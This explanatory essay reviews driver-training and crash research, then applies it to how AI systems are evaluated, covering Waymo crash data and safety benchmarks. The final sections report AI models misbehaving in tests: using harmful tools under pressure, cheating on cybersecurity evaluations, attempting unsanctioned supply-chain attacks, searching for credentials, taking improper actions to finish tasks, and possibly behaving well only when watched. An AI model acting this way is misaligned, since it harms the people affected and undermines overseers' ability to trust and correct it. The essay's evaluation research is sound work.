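Crash risk is also linked to drivers' lives outside the car. Helman and colleagues describe a survey of 7,075 drivers on a speed-awareness course, in which those with the worst sleeping habits were nearly three times as likely to have crashed as those with the best. The link remained after the researcher allowed for age and choice of speed.

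A course may not be able to change a driver's judgement or motives. A young man could agree in a classroom that friends are a distraction and still speed up when they tell him to. Helman and colleagues found that attempts to change driving style by changing attitudes had not yet had any real success, even when they used a well-established psychological theory.

### Second-phase courses and reformed lessons

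Austria brings new drivers back for more training after they have driven alone for a while, so that they have experiences to discuss. Finland did the same until 2018. According to SWOV, researchers found no fall in crash risk during the first 18 months with a licence after Finland introduced this second phase of training. This result is weaker evidence against the course than it seems, because Finns could take the course as late as two years after getting a licence, so much of the driving in those 18 months came before it.

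The evidence in favour of Austria's scheme is weak too. A second phase is hard to evaluate because new drivers' crash risk drops steeply in their first months anyway. If researchers only compared the same drivers before and after the course, they would credit it with a fall that was already under way. They need a comparison group of equally experienced drivers who did not take the course, and such drivers are hard to find once the course is compulsory.

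Simons-Morton and Ehsani also cite a survey of Finnish and Austrian drivers who had taken two-phase training. The drivers reported no benefit for safe driving, although the Finns thought the lessons on saving fuel had helped them.

Denmark changed its basic driving course in 1986, and crashes among new drivers fell. Researchers followed people trained under the old and new rules for five and a half years. The drop came mostly in the first year, and mostly in collisions with other vehicles and manoeuvring crashes. Single-vehicle crashes did not change. If the new course had made people drive more slowly, these should have fallen too. The pattern fits better with drivers learning to judge traffic situations, but later licensing could explain part of the fall.

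In a Swedish experiment, Gregersen (1994) aimed to teach learners both scanning and self-knowledge before the driving test. *Systematic cooperation between driving schools and parents in driver education, an experiment* describes how nearly 2,000 17-year-olds were divided into two groups. One group learned only from parents or other private teachers. In the other, driving schools worked with the parents, learners described the road aloud as they drove, and special exercises let them experience the limits of their skill.

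The learners with professional support reported being slightly more careful and slightly less confident than the others. But they had a worse crash record than the others in their first year with a licence and a better one in their second. Over both years combined, the groups did not differ significantly. Gregersen suggests that the supported learners had too much to think about at first and could use what they had learned only once driving took less effort. The change between years could also be due to chance. In either case, their lower confidence did not bring fewer crashes in the first year, when drivers most needed protection.

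An Australian workshop came closest to teaching the top row of the matrix. Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe a study of more than 20,000 young people, some of whom had chosen to attend one of two one-day workshops in addition to ordinary driver education. One workshop covered driving risks. The other also covered risk-taking in general, resilience and empowerment, and people who attended it had fewer crashes than those who attended neither.

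Attendees had chosen to take part, which could explain the difference. However, SWOV reports that the researcher Senserrick judged general resilience training more effective than a hazard perception course. If the people on both kinds of course were equally keen, self-selection would be less of a problem. But activities after the resilience workshop varied by region, so local differences may have contributed. Randomly assigning whole schools to one workshop or the other would be a fairer test.

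### The Swedish telephone company

The largest crash reductions came from an experiment with adults at work. The Swedish telephone company Televerket asked a road research institute which safety measures would reduce crashes among its drivers. The researchers formed five groups of about 900 drivers from management sections matched on earlier crash risk and type of area. Four groups each got a different measure and the fifth got none.

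Gregersen's *Company car drivers* (1999) gives the changes in crash rates. *Road safety improvement in large companies* (1996) compares the groups with the control group on crashes per distance driven over the two years after the measures.

| Group | Change in crash rate | Improvement over the control group | Crash costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group discussion | 55.8% lower | Yes | Lower |
| Driver training | 39.7% lower | Yes | Lower |
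| Bonus for driving without crashes | 23.5% lower | None reported | Lower |
| Safety campaign | No significant change | None reported | Lower |
| No measure | No significant change | – | Not lower |

A fall of more than half from discussion alone would be remarkable, given how little most courses achieve. Discussion may work better than instruction because colleagues agree on what counts as acceptable driving and then see one another every day. In the matrix, this would be a change in group norms. It would also explain why a campaign, which delivers safety messages but requires no commitment from drivers, had less effect.

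The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers matched about 30 management sections, not individual drivers, so a new manager or a change of work in a few sections could have affected a whole group's result. Drivers who had discussed safety with colleagues might also have been less willing to report minor damage. Under-reporting is less likely to explain the whole effect, though, because costs also fell and costly crashes are harder to hide.

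The driver training also lowered crashes, so the experiment does not show that only discussion works. *Road safety improvement in large companies* describes the training as having a "rather unusual design", and Gregersen points out that the researchers did not compare it with other kinds of training. Employers can also require attendance and follow up every crash, which nobody can do for a teenager driving the family car. The experiment is good evidence that training at work can lower drivers' crash rates, but a second company would need to repeat it before anyone relied on a figure such as 56%.

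### The early fall in crashes

New drivers improve a great deal without any course. Helman and colleagues describe an American survey in which 911 high-school students reported their crashes and how far they had driven since getting a licence:

| Miles driven since licensing | Crashes per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|
| First 250 | 3.2 |
| 250 to 500 | 1.8 |
| 500 to 750 | 1.3 |
| 750 to 1,000 | About 0.7 |
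| 1,000 to 3,500 | Between 0.5 and 1.0 |

The crash rate fell by more than three-quarters within 1,000 miles. The later figures are imprecise, since a rate of 0.7 over 250 miles means only about 16 crashes even if every student drove that far. But Norwegian surveys also found a steep fall. *Accident risk among novice drivers* (Sagberg, 1997), which used a questionnaire sent to about 23,000 people aged 18 to 20, reported that crash risk halved in the first nine or ten months of driving.

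Growing up cannot explain much of such a quick fall in crash risk, and the Canadian figures showed a fall among older beginners too. Driving less cannot explain it either, because the American rates are per mile. New drivers also don't seem to become more law-abiding. In British data that Helman and colleagues cite, new drivers reported more speeding and running of red lights over their first three years, while their crash risk fell.

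These drivers' style apparently gets worse, yet they crash less, so they must be getting better at something. This is some of the best evidence that skill protects drivers. They may also learn which trips and roads to avoid, which is closer to judgement than to car control.

New drivers probably learn little about basic car handling once they drive alone. Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that most learners master steering, smooth braking and keeping in lane in about six hours, well before that point. They also describe a study that filmed 42 new drivers and their parents at the same junctions. At first the new drivers checked their mirrors and signalled more often than their parents, but they did both less as they gained experience. They had begun by following a routine, and later signalled mainly when other cars were present.

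New drivers do not all improve at the same rate. In a study of 42 novices, about a third had few or no crashes and near-crashes in 18 months, and another third had many for six months and then improved quickly. The rest had many throughout. Experience alone apparently did not make this last group safer, and they may have lacked the motivation to drive safely more than the ability.

Drivers' responses to developing danger change with experience. Helman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed people films of road hazards and measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with arousal. New drivers who had driven more than 1,000 miles responded much like people who had been driving for three years or more. New drivers who had driven less responded to fewer of the hazards.

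### Hazard anticipation training

If new drivers crash less over time because they learn to spot danger sooner, a course that teaches this directly should prevent some of their early crashes. In an American analysis of police reports on drivers aged 16 to 19, poor visual scanning was a main failure in 43.6% of crashes. A typical hidden hazard is a pedestrian who may step out from behind a van parked beside a crossing.

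Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, tested a brief computer course on 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at one of six licensing offices. Each office ran the full course one week and only its opening test the next, so the date of a teenager's visit determined whether they got the training. The researchers then checked state records for a year.

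On average, drivers who took the course spotted 2.0 of nine hazards before the training and 6.8 after it. The comparison group did not repeat the test, so some of this improvement may come from seeing the same scenes twice. The table gives the average number of crashes per driver.

| Age | Men, no course | Men, course | Women, no course | Women, course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.080 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
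| 17 | 0.129 | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| 18 | 0.116 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.100 |

Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). Trained women had 10.7% more crashes than untrained women, but this difference was not significant. The course had no effect on traffic violations, as one would expect if it taught people where to look without changing how fast they wanted to drive.

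Other details make the result for men less convincing. The benefit appeared only at 17 and 18, while men of 16 crashed slightly more after the course. Untrained men of 17 and 18 had by far the highest rates in the table, so the comparison group may have had an unlucky year. Drivers who scored better on the hazard test did not crash less, although they should have if spotting hazards protected them. Thomas and colleagues found no significant effect for men and women combined. A rough calculation from their figures gives about 10% fewer crashes overall, which would be very worthwhile for a short computer course, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

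NHTSA commissioned a replication in 2017. The project record, NHTSA's *Hazard Perception and Distracted Driving Training Intervention for Teens*, calls the original effect on men unexpectedly large and gives no reason why women did not benefit. The plan was to recruit 10,000 new drivers aged 16 to 19 and randomly assign them to a longer version of the course or a video about vehicle maintenance. The record gives the end of 2024 as the expected completion date but still lists the trial as active.

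NHTSA is planning a smaller study. In its request for approval, *Factors That Influence Effectiveness of Hazard Anticipation and Attention Maintenance Training*, the agency identifies only one hazard anticipation course that has reduced crashes and acknowledges that nobody has replicated the difference between men and women. It also cites a 32% reduction among 18-year-old men, but that result comes from one favourable age group. The new study will test 168 people in a simulator, so it can show whether they drive differently there but not whether they crash less.

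Earlier research that NHTSA cites suggests that such training works better for young people who are less thrill-seeking and less aggressive. This finding has not been replicated either, but it fits the matrix, since a driver who spots a van by a crossing must also be willing to slow down.

Britain made hazard perception part of its theory test in November 2002. Helman and colleagues credit this with substantial reductions in some types of crash. A compulsory test may do more than a voluntary course, because people have to reach a standard before they can drive alone. It is also harder to evaluate, because every new driver takes it, leaving no comparison group.

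The Pennsylvania trial of driving lessons and an online hazard course may give a clearer answer. Walshe and colleagues expect the lessons to do more to help learners pass the driving test, but they expect the online course to reduce hard braking more, which would make it the better preparation for the road.

### Practice before driving alone

Learners could also gain experience by driving with an adult beside them. In September 1993 Sweden lowered the age for starting to practise from 17½ to 16 and kept the licence age at 18. According to the Department for Transport's *Changes to the licensing system in Sweden*, 45% to 50% of the age group started early, and these learners practised for about 118 hours, compared with an average of 47 hours under the old rules. Practice makes the basic tasks automatic, which leaves more attention for other road users and for what may happen next.

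After the change, new Swedish drivers had about 15% fewer crashes per kilometre. Those who had started early had about 40% fewer, while the others did not improve. Some of the 40% is probably due to self-selection, since the early starters came from somewhat better-off families. But self-selection cannot explain the 15% fall, which covers all new drivers. If the reform did nothing for those who started later, it would have had to cut the early starters' crashes by roughly 30% to produce that fall. This assumes nothing else made new drivers safer in those years.

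In 1994, Norway lowered the age at which learners could start practising from 17 to 16. Sagberg (2000), in *Novice drivers' crash risk*, used reports from 10,300 new drivers and found no significant change in crash risk. However, learners had barely increased their practice, so the result is little evidence of what happens when they do practise more. Sagberg concluded that practice would have to increase considerably to have a measurable effect.

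A little extra practice may raise crash risk. In *Driver training, driving experience, and crash risk*, Sagberg (2002) analysed answers from about 30,000 new drivers and found that crash risk after licensing rose with the amount of training, then fell. He suggests that people with very little training drive cautiously because they know how little they have had, while a moderate amount raises confidence more than skill. He did not test this explanation, and learners who practise different amounts may differ in other ways.

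Norwegian learners drove about 2,000 km on average before getting a licence. Sagberg estimated that another 3,000 to 5,000 km would reduce injury crashes the most, counting both the learning period and the first year of driving alone. The Swedish experience is consistent with this. At an average of 40 km/h, the early starters' 118 hours come to about 4,700 km, compared with 1,900 km for learners under the old rules. But practice also causes some crashes, mostly minor ones, and Sagberg found that more than 1,000 km of extra practice might increase crashes that only damage property.

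Simons-Morton and Ehsani found no convincing evidence that more supervised practice makes people safer when they drive alone. Required hours vary from about 50 in many American states to 120 in the Australian state of Victoria, and no research supports any particular number. Sweden's results are better evidence for practice than their conclusion suggests, but learners there chose to practise more, and requiring reluctant families to fill in a logbook may achieve less.

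What learners do during practice may matter as much as how many hours they practise. Helman and colleagues describe a 1979 Californian trial in which learners randomly assigned to a course with some practice on an off-road range later had about 30% fewer crashes than those who trained only on the road. The researchers did not adjust for how much each group drove afterwards and had no untrained group.

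Supervisors also do part of the driving task for the learner. Recordings of parents with their learners show them giving directions, pointing out hazards and telling the learner to slow down or turn off the music. This keeps crashes rare during practice but leaves the learner with fewer decisions to make. Simons-Morton and Ehsani suggest that adults should gradually take learners into harder conditions and explain the general rule behind each instruction, such as why to slow down on any street with parked cars. Even then, learners get no practice at driving friends home late at night without an adult in the car.

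## What the driver findings can say about AI systems

People may expect a more capable AI system to be a safer one, much as they expect a skilled driver to crash less. The driver studies suggest an argument against this:

1. Among drivers, skill and safe conduct are different things, and better control of a car has seldom brought fewer crashes.
2. An AI system's capability and its conduct may also be different things.
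3. If they are, a high score on a test of capability is not a safety score.

The first premise is well supported for car control. The second needs evidence from AI systems, because findings about drivers can only show that skilled people don't always behave safely. The conclusion is that nobody can infer an AI system's safety from a capability test. It doesn't predict that capable systems will behave badly.

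The driver findings are more useful for deciding how to evaluate AI systems than for predicting what those systems will do. Students who took the full DeKalb County course did better on road tests than those who took the short one, but they had no fewer crashes. Evaluations of AI systems should therefore count harmful actions in real use, both per task and in total. A company comparing two systems should also assign tasks to them at random, because people choosing between them would probably give the harder tasks to the newer one.

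### Where the comparison with drivers fails

The leading explanation for the driver findings is that drivers set their own pace and use new skill to go faster. AI systems have no obvious equivalent. An AI system's developer trains its dispositions, and the business that runs it (the operator) decides which tools it can use and which actions need a person's approval. Making the system more capable therefore need not make it riskier.

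Limits set from outside can even produce a perfect score, just as a speed limiter would get a car through a speed check whoever was driving. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested how models respond to harmful requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 because the companies' filters had blocked the requests before they reached the models.

Training that rewards an AI system for finishing tasks can still make it act like a driver in a hurry. The AI company Anthropic reports in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model was sometimes willing to take improper actions to complete difficult tasks.

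Greater capability can also make an AI system more harmful, whereas more skill can only help a driver whose car is already sliding. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) note in *Safetywashing* that more capable AI systems should have fewer accidents but could do more harm if people misuse them. A more capable system could also do more harm if it misbehaves without anyone asking it to. Anthropic's risk assessment treats harm as requiring both an attempt and a success, and capability makes success more likely.

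### Riskier work for more capable systems

Earlier licensing has a closer counterpart. Just as a course could lower crashes per driver and still raise crashes per student, a system that behaves better on each task can do more harm in total if people give it more to do:

expected harm = number of tasks × harmful actions per task × average harm per action

Suppose a new model takes half as many harmful actions per task as the old one, but its operator gives it three times as many tasks and each harmful action does twice as much damage. Expected harm then triples (0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3).

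Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview makes this argument by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. An experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs. Anthropic writes that "increases in scope and capability can more than cancel out an increase in caution", in a passage that appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

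The institute calls the analogy faulty because it treats AI risk as a matter of trust between an expert and a client. This criticism is fair for the guide example, where the clients agreed to the climb, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on consent.

In its risk report, Anthropic applies the argument to Mythos Preview. It describes the model as apparently its best-aligned release yet, meaning the one that best follows its developer's intentions, but also as more capable and used more autonomously than earlier models. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating is Anthropic's judgement, not a count of harm. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the new rating isn't evidence that harder work had increased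 the risk.

Teenagers with a licence largely decide for themselves how much to drive, but an operator can control how much work a new model does. The operator can add work in stages, much as graduated licensing lifts restrictions on new drivers, and stop if the failures become too harmful.

### Driverless cars

Automated cars are the AI systems most comparable to human drivers, because researchers can count crashes for both. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. It compares their crash rates with human rates from police reports and state mileage figures. Waymo summarizes the result as 79% fewer injury crashes for its cars.

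A news account quoted by Human Progress gives the reductions by type:

| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|
| At intersections | 96% |
| Single-vehicle | 93% |
| With pedestrians | 92% |
| With cyclists | 82% |
| With motorcyclists | 82% |
| Side-impact | 74% |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often* notes that the earlier studies, though peer-reviewed, came from Waymo itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since made its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*. Its researchers examined 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged that only 22% would have qualified for a police report. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the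 same places and years.

With 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. A larger uncertainty is which crashes count as reportable, but even if the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still be 36% lower. The comparison may also understate the reduction, because it counts Waymo crashes that should be reported but leaves out human crashes that nobody reported.

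Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were also rear-ended 40% less often. A driver has limited control over being hit from behind, so part of the overall gap may come from where the cars drive or how the researchers selected crashes. If those factors explain the whole 40%, a correction similar to Janke's induced exposure leaves Waymo's cars with about 47% fewer crashes overall and 85% fewer in which they rear-end another vehicle. This probably corrects too much, since a car that brakes smoothly is easier to avoid hitting.

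TechSpot also questions the benchmark, because the human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. The average is a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, if the taxis replace ordinary driving. It is less useful for separating skill from style, since Waymo's cars may crash less because they see and react better, or because they never race or drive drunk.

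The results therefore don't contradict the driver studies. Designers set a self-driving car's driving style, so it doesn't start cornering faster when its sensors improve. In this respect it resembles the bus and tram drivers on fixed schedules, whose skill did seem to reduce crashes. The company could still lose the safety gain by sending its cars onto harder roads or programming them to accept smaller gaps in traffic.

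Waymo's own later figures show no sign of that so far. EVwire's *Waymo safety update* reports that Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 220 million miles to March 2026. Waymo also claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 45 fewer than expected, which implies about three crashes instead of 48. By June the total was 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo. Such claims are hard to check independently because companies must report crashes but not mileage. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that IIHS considers the current data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

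### Whether safety scores rise with capability

Language models, which produce text and increasingly carry out tasks on computers, have no single outcome as clear as a crash, so researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues asked whether models that score well on capability benchmarks also score well on safety benchmarks. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and correlated it with each safety score. A positive correlation means more capable models tended to do better on safety.

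| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday right and wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

More capable models did better where the benchmark tested moral or factual knowledge and worse on two tests of behaviour. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring each benchmark. The estimates are also rough, because there were only 26 models and several came from the same developers. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.50 is compatible with anything from about −0.74 to −0.14.

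The choice of measure also matters for calibration. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of 0.20. A developer could use the first measure to present a more accurate model as better at judging its own limits.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested newer models and measured capability with two knowledge tests. They later added more models for two of the three outcomes.

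| Outcome | Correlation, 2024–25 models | Correlation, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Completes simulated retail tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | Not measured |
| Avoids blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Models with more knowledge completed more tasks, but they weren't consistently safer. Neither change between the two sets is statistically significant, so the data don't show that the relationship is improving. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they tested 18. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another, which suggests that training matters, although there were only a few models from each developer.

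A model can also score well on a safety benchmark because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe, just as someone who can't start a car has no crashes. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score among 18 models, but one of the lowest scores on a hard science test.

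*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove this problem by giving models a safe tool and a harmful one that could both do the job. The safe tool then kept returning errors while messages pressed the model to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 79% of scenarios. When asked, models on average labelled the harmful tools unsafe more than 99% of the time, yet they still used them under pressure. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that a model's general capability is largely unrelated to its tendency to use the harmful tool. The test is deliberately severe, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often models misbehave in ordinary work.

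Two studies from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no simple trend either. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces under varying circumstances. Overall, circumstances that gave a model a strategic reason to misbehave, such as a threat to replace it, influenced capable models no more than weaker ones. There was some evidence that capable models responded more to a conflict between their assigned goals and people's wishes.

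In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes broke the rules of cybersecurity tests, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI attributes much of the difference between models to training. It adds that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in more damaging ways.

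A more recent result is similar. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's lives. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of 15 models, but it scored barely higher on avoiding harm than Kimi-K2.6, which was 1.06 points behind it on capability.

### Newer models compared with older ones

In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's previous models. These attacks target software that other people's systems depend on. Such a comparison can show that a newer, more capable model doesn't always behave better, but not that capability was the cause, because the models also differ in their training.

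By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the company's own tests, Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI simulation, Astra had 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

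Both sets of results could be right, since a model can behave better across ordinary tasks and worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. An outside critic argues in *GPT-6 Astra the system card, alignment and what comes next* that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, much as a learner may drive more carefully beside an examiner.

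The behaviour of Anthropic's models hasn't improved steadily with each release. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rates the model's behaviour as slightly worse than that of the older Mythos Preview, about the same as that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of all its other earlier models. AISI has also investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during a cybersecurity test. A model can behave well on average across its developer's tests and still fail seriously on rare occasions, just as most drivers with poor judgement get through a given year without a crash.
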